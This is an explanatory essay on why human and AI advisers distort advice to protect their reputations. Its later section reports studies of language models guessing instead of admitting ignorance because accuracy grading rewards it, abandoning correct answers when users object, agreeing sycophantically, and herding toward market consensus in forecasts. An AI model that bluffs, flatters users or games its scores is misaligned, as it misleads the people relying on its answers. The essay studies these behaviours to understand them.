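An adviser can sometimes keep an outcome out of its record by advising against action. If it persuades investors not to fund a new company, they may never find out whether the company would have succeeded. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, study an adviser whose audience learns more about the outcome when the adviser is more optimistic, because more people then invest or buy.

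Suppose the company has a 40% chance of success, and the adviser's signal is as reliable as in the retailer's case, or right 70% of the time on average. This adviser has a favourable signal, which raises the chance of success to 61%. Assume that the evaluator expects honest advice:

| After a favourable signal | Expected reputation if the outcome always becomes known | Expected reputation if it becomes known only after investment |
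|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommends investing | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| Adviser recommends against it | 0.353 | 0.537 |

The adviser does better by being honest if everyone will learn the outcome anyway. But if rejecting the company hides the outcome, the adviser does better by rejecting it, even though it thinks the company will probably succeed. The evaluator then sees only advice that agrees with the original odds and has nothing to check it against.

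A good reputation can make this worse. A famous critic's bad review may keep nearly everyone away from a film, while enough people will see a film despite an unknown critic's bad review to reveal whether it is any good. Camara and Dupuis find a range of priors at which the less reputable adviser can give credible advice and the more reputable one can't. Online customer reviews could reduce the problem by giving the audience another way to learn the outcome.

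### Wording that avoids a bad mark

Advice can also be impossible to score even when the event it predicts happens. An adviser might say that "a recession is coming" without giving a date. If the chance of a recession is 15% each year, someone who knows nothing else has an 80% chance of being right within ten years. Saying that a recession "could" come is safer still, since no outcome contradicts it. If eight of an adviser's twenty such warnings come true, the adviser can advertise those eight, and nobody can show that the other twelve were wrong.

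Leaving out conditions, as in the earlier factory permit example, also protects a reputation. The expert in *Why do experts give simple advice?* can either recommend an action outright or say when to take it. If the action is good half the time, the simple advice to take it is right 50% of the time, however able the expert is. Conditional advice is more reliable when the expert is more able. If it is as reliable as the signal in the retailer's case, it is right 70% of the time on average.

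The client learns nothing about the expert's ability from simple advice, so the expert's reputation stays at 0.5. Conditional advice raises it to 0.643 if right and lowers it to 0.167 if wrong, so its average is also 0.5. If the client will rehire the expert only if its reputation is at least 0.5, simple advice guarantees the job, but conditional advice loses it 30% of the time. An expert who also cares about the client will still give simple advice if the job is worth more to it than two-thirds of the value it places on one correct decision.

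This result depends on how the expert values reputation. If each gain in reputation is worth as much as an equal loss, the expert gives the more useful advice. The model also assumes that the client doesn't know which conditions matter, and so can't blame the expert for omitting one. Experts may also have better reasons to simplify, such as avoiding detail that would lead a patient to make mistakes.

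### Admitting ignorance

Sometimes the most useful answer is "I don't know". Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, explain why advisers rarely give it, even when no one could have known the answer. In their model, a good adviser learns the answer if the question is answerable and otherwise knows that it isn't. A bad adviser learns neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable.

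Suppose that half of advisers are good, half of questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. If everyone were honest, three-quarters of advisers would say "I don't know", and only a third of those would be good, so admitting ignorance would give an adviser a reputation of 0.33. An adviser who guessed would be right half the time, and a right answer would give them a reputation of 1, since honest advisers answer only when they know. Even if a wrong answer reduced their reputation to zero, guessing would give them an average reputation of 0.5.

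Backus and Little find that when advisers care only about their reputation, checking their answers against outcomes is never enough to make them admit ignorance. They also argue that a wrong answer shouldn't reduce an adviser's reputation to zero, because a good adviser facing an unanswerable question has the same reasons to guess as a bad one.

Now suppose the evaluator finds out whether the question was answerable, but not what the right answer was. A good adviser never needs to answer an unanswerable question, so anyone who does so looks bad. In the numerical example, there is a stable result in which good advisers are always honest and bad ones guess half the time:

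| Adviser's response | Reputation if the question was answerable | Reputation if it was unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer | 0.67 | 0 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0.67 |

Bad advisers do equally well by guessing or admitting ignorance, because they can't tell which column they are in. Good advisers know their column and lose their reputation if they bluff.

An evaluator could ask other experts whether a question was answerable, even if those experts don't try to answer it. Later events sometimes show whether it was, as when an election turns out so close that nobody could reasonably have called it. Backus and Little therefore suggest that companies with hard questions should have experts manage other experts. A manager who sees only whether the answer was right will reward some lucky guesses and discourage advisers from admitting that they don't know.

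## Why would an adviser hold back a correct but unpopular warning?

Backus and Little describe bad advisers who bluff because they have nothing to tell. Other advisers withhold important information even when they are confident that it is true.

Here, a warning is correct if the evidence justifies it. An engineer who says that a machine has a 5% chance of a dangerous fault is correct if 5% is the right figure, even though 19 out of 20 such machines will turn out to be sound. The engineer may keep quiet because the evaluator disagrees or suspects a hidden motive, because a false alarm would hurt the engineer's reputation more than a confirmed fault would help it, or because the scoring formula gives rare disasters almost no weight.

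### The evaluator's opinion as the mark

Many recommendations are never shown to be right or wrong. A company that builds one factory design doesn't find out what the other would have cost. If it still wants to reward careful advice, it often has only the supervisor's own opinion to judge that advice against.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to agree with their supervisors when the firm can judge their work only subjectively. The pressure to conform comes from the firm's need to make them work hard, so it can arise even if the supervisor isn't vain.

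*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the theory, describes a boss who wants to estimate a number and already has a rough estimate. An employee can produce a second estimate, and more work makes it more accurate. For example, suppose the number is the cost of a factory, and the boss's estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of $2 million. The employee's estimate has a typical error of $4 million if done carelessly and $2 million if done carefully. The boss's and employee's errors are independent, and the employee's pay falls as the squared gap between the two estimates grows.

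With the cost in millions, that squared gap averages 4² + 2² = 20 for careless work and 2² + 2² = 8 for careful work. Rewarding agreement therefore encourages effort, as long as the employee doesn't know what the supervisor thinks. An employee who finds out can reduce the gap to zero by repeating the supervisor's figure, without doing any work.

Suppose a supervisor estimates $10 million, and an employee's careful work gives an equally reliable estimate of $14 million. The best estimate is then $12 million. If the employee reports $10 million, the supervisor won't move towards $12 million, and a supervisor who suspects nothing will become more confident because the two estimates agree. Even a rumour about the supervisor's opinion causes some of this damage, because the employee will then report a figure between the rumour and their honest estimate. Comparing employees with one another instead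 of with the supervisor gives each a reason to find out what the others will say.

Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that their workers stay honest. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that firms can get both effort and truthful reports from workers with optimally designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts. This is a reason to look for better contracts, but it helps less when the reward is a promotion or a good word from the boss that no contract specifies.

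Overcoming Bias raises a different objection. A boss in this position should hide their opinion until the employee has reported, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these bosses' own superiors judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them, but it gives no data for this. If it is right, telling supervisors to keep their opinions to themselves won't work, because they benefit from the agreement. Developers can also use human approval as the score when they train a language model, and the resulting tendency to agree with users is called sycophancy.

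### A warning that looks like bias

An evaluator who can check the outcome may still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct warning. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies an adviser whose listener is unsure of the adviser's motives, not the adviser's ability. One example is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but didn't want to seem soft on communism.

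Suppose a minister is deciding how much to spend on flood defences. Serious flooding is as likely as not, and the adviser's evidence about it is right 75% of the time. The minister thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is unbiased and wants the right level of spending. Otherwise the adviser favours the construction industry and will call for more spending whatever the evidence. If unbiased advisers are honest, the minister should revise that 80% as follows:

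| Chance that the adviser is unbiased | If serious flooding occurs | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser warned of flooding | 75% | 50% |
| Adviser didn't warn | 100% | 100% |

An adviser who correctly warns of flooding still loses reputation, because biased advisers always give the warning and unbiased ones give it only when the evidence supports it. An adviser whose warning is wrong loses more. In the models of ability described earlier, an adviser could protect its reputation by being right. Here, as Morris points out, even an adviser who knew for certain that the flood was coming would look better if it said nothing.

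Morris's unbiased adviser shares the minister's aims and cares about its reputation only because it wants the minister to listen next time. To work out when such an adviser would lie, we can put spending on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is right if serious flooding is coming and 0 is right if it isn't. The harm from a wrong decision is the square of its distance from the right level.

An adviser with evidence of flooding who keeps quiet raises the expected harm from today's decision from 0.19 to 0.44. If the minister consults it again on a similar question, its better reputation will lower the expected harm from that decision from 0.195 to 0.188. The lie is therefore worthwhile only if the later decision matters about 34 times as much as today's. (This assumes that a biased adviser cares equally about both decisions, in which case it does best by always giving the warning.)

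The factor of 34 is fairly reassuring about an adviser who cares only about good decisions. Such an adviser would suppress warnings on minor matters to protect its influence on major ones, and Morris observes that concern for reputation does harm when the current decision is relatively unimportant. But his analysis of the first decision applies whatever the reason for wanting a good reputation. An adviser who expects to lose its job if it seems biased may care far more about its reputation than about the flood, so the factor of 34 is no reason to expect a warning from it.

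If advisers care enough about their reputations, the minister learns nothing from them. Once unbiased advisers start withholding warnings, a warning becomes stronger evidence of bias and has less influence on spending. Biased advisers then have less reason to give one, so they eventually keep quiet too, and silence no longer distinguishes the unbiased advisers.

The minister still has good reasons to consider advisers' motives. Biased advisers sometimes moderate their advice to look unbiased, and the minister learns whom to trust in future. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss from withheld warnings, so ignoring bias could make the minister's decisions worse.

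The result also depends on which bias the minister suspects. If biased advisers might lean in either direction, and the evidence can point only one way or the other, honest advisers can report it without harming their reputations. If the evidence can also fall in between, Morris expects advisers to cluster in the middle. An adviser is more likely to speak up if it likes telling the truth for its own sake. If it can later prove what evidence it had, concern for reputation can also make it honest. The problem is therefore most serious when a warning rests on judgment rather than on a document the minister can read.

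### What a visible failure costs

An evaluator who trusts an adviser's motives may still make warnings risky for the adviser. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who recommends either a risky option or a safe one. The risky option visibly succeeds or fails, while the safe one reveals nothing, so the expert's reputation doesn't change.

A warning can put an adviser's record at risk, even when it calls for caution. Suppose an engineer can recommend stopping a production line to inspect a machine. Everyone will see whether the inspection finds a fault or wastes a day. If the engineer recommends carrying on, nobody opens the machine to check whether that advice was right.

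Let *p* be the chance that the inspection finds a fault. Finding one adds *S* to the engineer's reputation, plus any bonus *b* that the company pays for a success, measured in the same units. A wasted inspection costs *F*. The company follows a recommendation to inspect with probability *h*, and otherwise nothing happens to the engineer's reputation. The engineer's expected gain from recommending an inspection is

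*h*[*p*(*S* + *b*) − (1 − *p*)*F*]

This is positive when *p*(*S* + *b*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. Rearranging gives the cutoff above which the engineer will speak up:

*p* > *F* / (*S* + *b* + *F*)

| Reputation gained by success (*S*) | Reputation lost by failure (*F*) | Bonus for success (*b*) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 50% |
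| 0.05 | 0.20 | 3.75 | 5% |

None of these rows includes how much the company stands to lose. If an inspection costs 1 and a fault left alone costs 20, the company should inspect whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%. An engineer with a cutoff of 80% will say nothing about a machine with a 60% chance of a fault, although not inspecting it costs the company 12 on average. A bonus can correct this, but it would have to be 3.75, or 75 times what the engineer's reputation gains from a success. The company would also need a different bonus for each level of stakes.

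The same formula gives a cutoff of 62.5% for Holmström's manager, who wouldn't propose a project with a 55% chance of success. In Chevalier and Ellison's study, the effects of good and bad results on young fund managers' risk of being fired imply a cutoff of 85% for a bet that would win or lose the same amount.

The chance that the company will listen, *h*, cancels out of the cutoff, so an engineer the company nearly always ignores should speak up in exactly the same cases as one it nearly always follows. If a committee rejected half of all proposed inspections, half as many would be carried out and the company would learn more slowly how good its engineers are, but the rejections wouldn't discourage engineers from proposing more.

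That conclusion holds only if an ignored warning does the engineer no harm. Unpopular warnings usually annoy someone even when nobody acts on them. Suppose the engineer always loses 0.02 by raising the alarm, with *S* and *F* both at 0.20 and no bonus. The cutoff is then 55% if the company always listens, 60% if it listens half the time, and 100% if it listens one time in ten, so under those conditions engineers will stop warning a company that rarely acts on warnings.

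Lukyanov and Vlasova also find that the cutoff can rise with the expert's reputation, so the expert whom a company would most readily believe may need the strongest evidence before speaking. Suppose inspections find a fault 90% of the time when able engineers recommend them and 50% of the time when weak engineers do. If the company thinks an engineer has a 50% chance of being able, an inspection that finds a fault raises that figure to 64% and one that finds nothing lowers it to 17%, so the cutoff is 70%. If the company starts at 90%, finding a fault raises the figure only to 94%, while finding nothing lowers it to 64%, so the cutoff is 86%.

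In *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), clients' effort makes experts more cautious. Patients who trust a surgeon may follow instructions more carefully, which makes a bad result harder to blame on the patient. Experts in the model are also more cautious when they care more about the future. Lukyanov and Vlasova also note that an unknown expert may still take risks early on to build a record.

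These are predictions, and the caution isn't universal. As an expert's reputation grows, the cutoff rises only if failures become more damaging relative to the benefit of successes. It falls if successes at the top are especially revealing. Lukyanov and Vlasova expect senior experts to recommend risky options less often but succeed more often when they do. Better judgment could also produce that pattern, so it wouldn't prove that senior experts were withholding useful advice.

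The assumption that safe advice leaves reputation unchanged matters just as much. In *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025), evaluators learn something about the adviser from both the choice between the risky and safe options and the result. If able engineers recommended inspections more often than weak ones, for instance, "carry on" would suggest a weak engineer. Suppose that advice reduced the engineer's reputation by 0.04. With *S* at 0.05, *F* at 0.20 and a company that always listens, the cutoff would fall from 80% to 64%.

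Uninspected machines can also break down. If every undetected fault led to a breakdown that lowered the engineer's reputation by 0.20, the cutoff would fall from 80% to 44%. The model therefore fits best where the harm from silence appears years later, or where nobody could trace it to the adviser.

### Rare disasters and the score

Even a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score does little to encourage warnings about rare disasters. If an adviser knows that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening but says 0%, their expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001.

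If the event would cause a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 10. A precaution that costs 2 and prevents the whole loss is well worth taking, but a decision-maker who believes the 0% forecast won't take it.

Over 50 independent questions of this kind, the adviser who always says 0% has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never being wrong. That adviser's Brier score will then be zero, slightly better than that of an honest adviser who said 1% each time. If one disaster occurs, the honest adviser's mean score will be 0.0197 and the other's 0.0200, so an evaluator who rounded to two decimal places would see no difference.

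Scoring advisers by money instead of Brier scores doesn't solve the problem over a record of this length. Taking the precaution on all 50 questions costs 100, while skipping it costs 500 on average. But 60% of the time, skipping it costs nothing, and the honest adviser appears to have wasted 100. The 60% figure assumes the questions are independent. If all 50 depended on the same event, such as a financial crisis, the chance that skipping the precaution costs nothing would be 99%.

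Under the logarithmic score, an adviser can avoid the infinite penalty for a wrong 0% by saying 0.1% instead. Its penalty after a disaster will be larger than the honest adviser's (6.9 against 4.6), but it will still have the better record in the 60% of cases without a disaster, because any scoring formula can only count events that have already happened.

### Fund managers who sell insurance

In finance, an adviser can not only ignore a rare danger but get paid for taking it on. In 2010, the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young wrote about fund managers who imitate skill by accepting a risk of rare losses that their investors can't see coming.

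Suppose a safe investment earns 4% a year. The chance of a crash each year is 10%, but the market prices insurance against it as if the chance were 5%. One manager sells so much of this insurance that a crash would wipe out the fund. Another, who knows the real risk, buys the same amount.

| | Fund that sells insurance | Fund that buys insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Return in a year without a crash | 9.5% | −1.5% |
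| Return in a year with a crash | −100% | 108% |
| Average return | −1.5% | 9.5% |

There is a 59% chance of five years without a crash. In that case, the first manager will have beaten the safe return by more than five points every year, and the second will have lost money every year. Investors who compare their records will give their savings to the first manager and probably dismiss the second, who was right about the risk of a crash and had by far the better fund.

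Di Maggio (2015), in *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps*, models managers who care about their reputations and can either protect their investors against a crash or expose them to it. Managers may choose exposure because the income from selling insurance against a crash raises their returns and makes them look more skilled to investors, while betting on a crash is costly and damages their reputations in the short run.

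This choice depends partly on what investors do after a crash. If they withdraw from every fund, even a manager who protected them gets no credit for it. They may instead reward the few who saw the crash coming, as they did with John Paulson and Michael Burry after the American housing market collapsed. Di Maggio finds that managers may still prefer to sell insurance even then, because those who protect against a crash must first survive years of poor returns.

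The model implies that, in ordinary times, investors find it very hard to tell a skilled manager from one who sells disaster insurance. Di Maggio cites a 2012 study by Kelly and Jiang in which a significant part of hedge funds' returns could be viewed as payment for selling such insurance. Several good years are therefore weak evidence of skill unless the evaluator also knows what would have happened in a crash. The managers weren't necessarily deceiving anyone, because an investor can knowingly accept a rare loss in exchange for a higher return.

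### Warnings that remove their own evidence

A decision-maker who acts on a warning may prevent the event that would have proved it right. Suppose an adviser says a warehouse's pipes have a 30% chance of bursting this winter, and a rival says 0%. If the company does nothing and the adviser is right about the risk, the adviser can expect a Brier score of 0.21 and the rival 0.30. If the company insulates the pipes and they hold, the adviser scores 0.09 and the rival a perfect 0.

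After ten such winters, the adviser's record would contain ten forecasts of 30% and no burst pipes. An evaluator who didn't allow for the insulation would conclude that the adviser exaggerates. The company could test the warnings by ignoring some at random, but it would then have to accept some burst pipes.

This problem affects pay as well as scores. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) studies an employer whose agent learns early on whether a project is likely to succeed. The employer can get this information at no extra cost only if she won't use it to intervene and change the outcome. If she intervenes, the result is weaker evidence of how hard the agent worked at the start, so paying for good results gives the agent less reason to work. She therefore has to pay extra for the most useful early warnings, which are the ones she would act on.

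Some precautions leave evidence of whether the warning was correct. An engineer's inspection of a machine either finds a crack or doesn't, and the company can repair a crack before it causes harm. Insulating a pipe, calling off an investment or cancelling a military operation leaves no comparable evidence.

### False alarms

An evaluator who worries that advisers are withholding warnings could reward warnings, or at least stop punishing false alarms. In the engineer's case, ending the punishment would reduce *F*, and therefore the cutoff, to zero, so the engineer would recommend inspecting every machine.

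Suppose an engineer warns about all 100 of a company's machines, each of which has a 1% chance of a fault. Inspecting all of them costs 100 and saves 20 on average, so the company loses an average of 80 by following the advice. Because the engineer warns about every machine, the company also learns nothing about which to inspect first, just as if the engineer had never warned about any.

A bonus that depends on finding a fault is safer, but the company can still set it too high. With *S* at 0.05 and *F* at 0.20, a bonus of 3.75 gave the right cutoff of 5%. A bonus of 20 would lower the cutoff to about 1%, and the engineer would recommend inspections that cost five times what they save on average.

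Chen and Ishida (2014) reverse Morris's argument, showing that in some circumstances unbiased experts deliberately take a politically incorrect position to improve their reputations. They conclude that political incorrectness isn't necessarily a sign of blunt honesty. An evaluator who promotes people for giving unwelcome advice may therefore get more of it without learning more of what the advisers know.

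## Do AI advisers show the same distortions?

A language model can come to behave like an adviser protecting a career, such as an engineer who keeps quiet about a suspect machine. This can happen because the model's answers are scored and the scores have consequences.

Training is the most direct way for AI advisers to acquire these distortions. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a formula or a judge scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. If bluffing scores higher than admitting ignorance, training will make the model bluff more often, even if it has no concept of a track record.

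Selection can have the same effect without changing any model. A developer tests several versions and releases the one with the best scores, and buyers compare the released models in much the same way. If some versions happen to bluff and bluffing raises their scores, those versions are more likely to be released and chosen by buyers.

A model may also reason about how others will judge it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if the instructions mention a review committee, a model may try to predict what the committee would approve.

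Plain imitation can look like any of these. Models learn from text in which most people give the usual answer, so a model that only reproduces its training text will follow the consensus too. Different evidence would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Imitation of training text | The behaviour exists before anyone rewards the model's answers |
| Training on a score | The behaviour changes when developers change the scoring formula and nothing else |
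| Selection | The versions that developers or buyers reject show less of it than those they keep |
| Reasoning about the evaluator | The same model answers differently when it learns who will judge it and how, with no new facts about the question |

### Guessing when "I don't know" scores nothing

Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular language model tests reviewed in the paper, nine graded this way and the tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

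The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. If a model has 30% confidence in its answer, its expected score from guessing is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so it should abstain.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows follow from the first three:

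| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right, among questions answered | 24% | 46% |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | −51 | −4 |

An evaluator who ranks by accuracy would choose o4-mini, even though it is wrong almost three times as often as the other model. Selecting by accuracy would therefore favour guessing, but this comparison doesn't show that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways.

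*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* more directly tests the incentive to select. The researchers added a safeguard to four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, GPT-5's published scores imply that the safeguard cut its wrong answers from 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. All four models answered fewer questions correctly with the safeguard, so a developer who chose versions by accuracy would have discarded it.

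The best evidence on the effect of training comes from changing the reward. The usual reward gives one point for a right answer and none for a mistake or an admission of uncertainty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that also gives a point for admitting uncertainty. Before training with this reward, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rarely abstained. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual set, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its overall accuracy fell slightly. Under that formula alone, a model that never answered would get full marks, so a developer can also reward too much caution. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that varying the points for abstaining gave direct control over the trade-off between answering and abstaining.

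Some of a model's wrong answers don't come from grading, since a base model, which has learned only to predict text, also makes false statements. Kalai and colleagues explain that if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because nothing else in the text helps to predict them. They use grading to explain why later training doesn't remove the errors. An evaluator who catches a model inventing a fact therefore can't tell from the error alone whether the model learned to bluff.

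### Agreeing with the user

Prendergast's employee repeats the supervisor's estimate once he knows it. Sycophantic models do something similar, and researchers have often blamed developers' use of human approval as a reward. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They compared 13 versions of open models from five families at successive stages of training. The models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from four sets.

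In one test, researchers put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured how much it raised the probability of B. Every base model already responded to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. The researchers made ten comparisons between sources or wordings for each model family and question set. In 196 of the 200 cases, the difference went in the same direction in the base model and in the finished model trained from it. The deference therefore comes from the training text. Part of the effect isn't deference, since merely mentioning B as one of the options had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement.

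Counting changed answers can hide how much weight a model gives the user's opinion. Suppose one model favors its own answer over B by 3 to 1, and another favors its own by 20 to 1. If the user's opinion multiplies the odds of B by five in both, only the first model switches to B, although both gave the opinion the same weight. Yao and colleagues found that later training made models much firmer in their answers without making them much more accurate. A firmer model can look independent even if it gives the user's opinion just as much weight, and it is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

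The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason or an alternative. Base models mostly kept their correct answers. The finished models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they were least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in.

Naming an alternative had an even larger effect. When the user wrote "I think the answer is X" before the question, the models with later training gave the wrong answer X on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly alone. When the user wrote the same sentence in reply to a model's answer, the models switched to X on 61% to 100%. The user gave no more evidence in the second case, so most of that difference can't be a reasonable response to what the user knew.

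Even this behaviour doesn't need a reward for approval. It was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. In the Tülu 3 family, the model backed down most at that stage and later training on people's preferences reduced the problem, but in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. Imitating polite conversations may be enough to teach a model to back down, and preference training may then make the problem better or worse. The study covers small models that answer with a single letter, and models that reason first may behave differently.

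*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agreeableness is rewarded in three collections of human judgments that developers can use for training. In each, people had compared responses and picked the better one. The researchers measured how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the first collection, 8.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, though, it was 23.4 points in the second collection, which consists of votes by users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and −2.3 in the third, whose annotators came from five countries. Whether human approval rewards flattery seems to depend heavily on whom the developer asks and how.

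To test whether such a reward changes a model, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, using another language model to mark its answers. Some marking instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, and matching instructions played the same values down. The researchers then measured inappropriate agreement, which means agreeing with users when the model should have corrected or questioned them. After 1,000 training steps, it was 2.95 points higher when the instructions emphasized the values than when they played them down. This is direct evidence that training can cause the distortion, but the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce it. When values were picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

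Putting a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. The models may have inferred what the user wanted to hear, but that does not easily explain why a conversation with a different person also increased agreement. They may instead be reproducing the way people write when a conversation becomes personal.

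Other studies find related behaviour in advice. According to *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), the ELEPHANT test showed that models tend to protect users' good opinion of themselves and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. An adviser who tells each party to a dispute that they are right will get good marks from both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Ibrahim and others, who found that training models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

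Results on medical questions give some reason for optimism. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and found that within one family, Qwen 3, larger models deferred less. Its measure also corrects for random changes in answers, some of which would otherwise be counted as deference. This correction matters most for small models.

### Fashionable strategy advice

A manager who asks an AI system for a business strategy may get the answer that most management writers would give. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026), Romasanta, Thomas and Levina gave seven leading models seven choices between opposing strategies, such as whether to sell a distinctive product or compete on cost, and whether to use AI to assist workers or replace them. They posed each choice to each model 50 times.

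The models overwhelmingly recommended making products distinctive, assisting workers and putting the long term first. They differed substantially only on whether to explore new markets or make the most of existing business.

The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT in which they asked for pros and cons, told the model that it was the manager, reversed the order of the options or promised a reward for success. On the choices about distinctive products and assisting workers, none of these changes reduced the share of fashionable answers by as much as 2%. On the other five choices, they moved the answers by 22% on average, mainly because ChatGPT's answers depended on which option came first. In another 15,000 or more trials, the researchers varied the company, from a technology startup to a traditional construction firm. Even detailed descriptions didn't change ChatGPT's general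 leanings, and adding context moved the share of fashionable answers by only 11% on average.

The article treats an even split between the options as neutral, which is too strict. If a distinctive product suits most companies, a good adviser should usually recommend one. The weak response to context is better evidence of a problem, since cost leadership suits some companies well, including the article's examples of Walmart and Costco. But the study didn't measure outcomes for companies that followed the advice, so it doesn't show how much worse their decisions would have been.

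Romasanta and colleagues attribute the pattern to training text, in which words such as "collaboration" have pleasant associations and "commoditization" doesn't. Most of their evidence fits this explanation, that the models are imitating the text. A model trying to earn the promised reward might have responded more to the company's situation. The promise is a weak test, however, because it didn't specify which answer an evaluator would count as a success. Training on human approval could also have strengthened the pattern if raters favor fashionable advice. Running the same choices on base models would help to separate these explanations, but the study tested only finished models.

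When ChatGPT didn't have to choose between two strategies, it often recommended both, such as distinctive products and low costs. The researchers warn that companies that try this often fail at both. A human consultant might give the same answer to protect a record, because the consultant will have recommended whichever strategy works. A simpler explanation for ChatGPT's answer is that much business writing also avoids the choice.

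*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in several other fields, where models asked to recommend options repeatedly ranked AI first. The large amount of enthusiasm about AI in recent training text could explain this apparent self-promotion, whatever the models' developers rewarded.

### Forecasting models that learn from outcomes

Forecasting is the closest AI training comes to an adviser's track record. A developer collects questions that have already resolved, asks a model for probabilities and rewards it for a good Brier score or something similar. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models this way and tested them on 1,265 other questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. In one comparison, the most accurate model had a mean score of 0.199 (lower is better), and its probabilities differed from the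 actual frequencies by about 7 percentage points on average. A model that failed to give a usable probability scored 0.25, the same as for saying 50%, so not answering never had a better expected score than an honest answer.

A score of 0.199 is better than chance, but it may not show much forecasting skill. If 27% of the questions had resolved "yes", someone who always said 27% would have scored 0.197. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the general point that a low Brier score doesn't by itself show how much a model knows about individual questions.

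A scoring rule suits a model better than a person in one respect. Carvalho's risk-averse adviser moderates its forecasts to make its pay less variable, whereas this kind of training aims at the best average score, so an honest probability is rewarded most. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey, reports that adding the Brier score to a reward for correct answers improved both accuracy and calibration. Here, improving the record and improving the forecasts are largely the same thing, at least for events that the forecast can't influence.

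The incentive changes if the developer rewards agreement with the market instead. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the best available stand-in for true probabilities where it doesn't use outcomes. Suppose the price implies 60%, but the model's evidence justifies 75%. If the reward is based on the Brier score, the model does best on average by forecasting 75%. If the reward is based on the squared distance from the price, a forecast of 75% gets a penalty of 0.0225, while a forecast of 60% gets none. Training on that reward would teach the model to repeat the consensus, as human advisers do when they herd.

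Models also follow market prices they can see. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) included market data in the questions for a test called Prophet Arena, and most models' forecasts stayed close to the market's. This may not be herding, since an honest forecaster with little to add should also stay near the price.

A better test is whether combining the model's forecast with the market price predicts outcomes better than the price alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports this test for a forecasting system built on language models. On heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the system, but the most accurate weighted average of the two gave the system about a third of the weight and beat both. If the price were 60% and the system said 75%, that average would be 65%. A system that copied the price couldn't have produced this improvement, so this one contributed information of its own.

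There is some evidence of shading too. In Prophet Arena, when market probabilities were close to 100%, models given additional sources tended to give lower ones. The effect was stronger in some models, such as Llama 4 Scout, than in GPT-5 or Grok 4. However, the comparison covered only outcomes that happened, and among those the more confident forecast always looks better. Suppose the market gives 100 outcomes a 95% chance, a model gives them 85%, and 85 happen. The model's forecast is exactly right, but it looks underconfident if we count only those 85.

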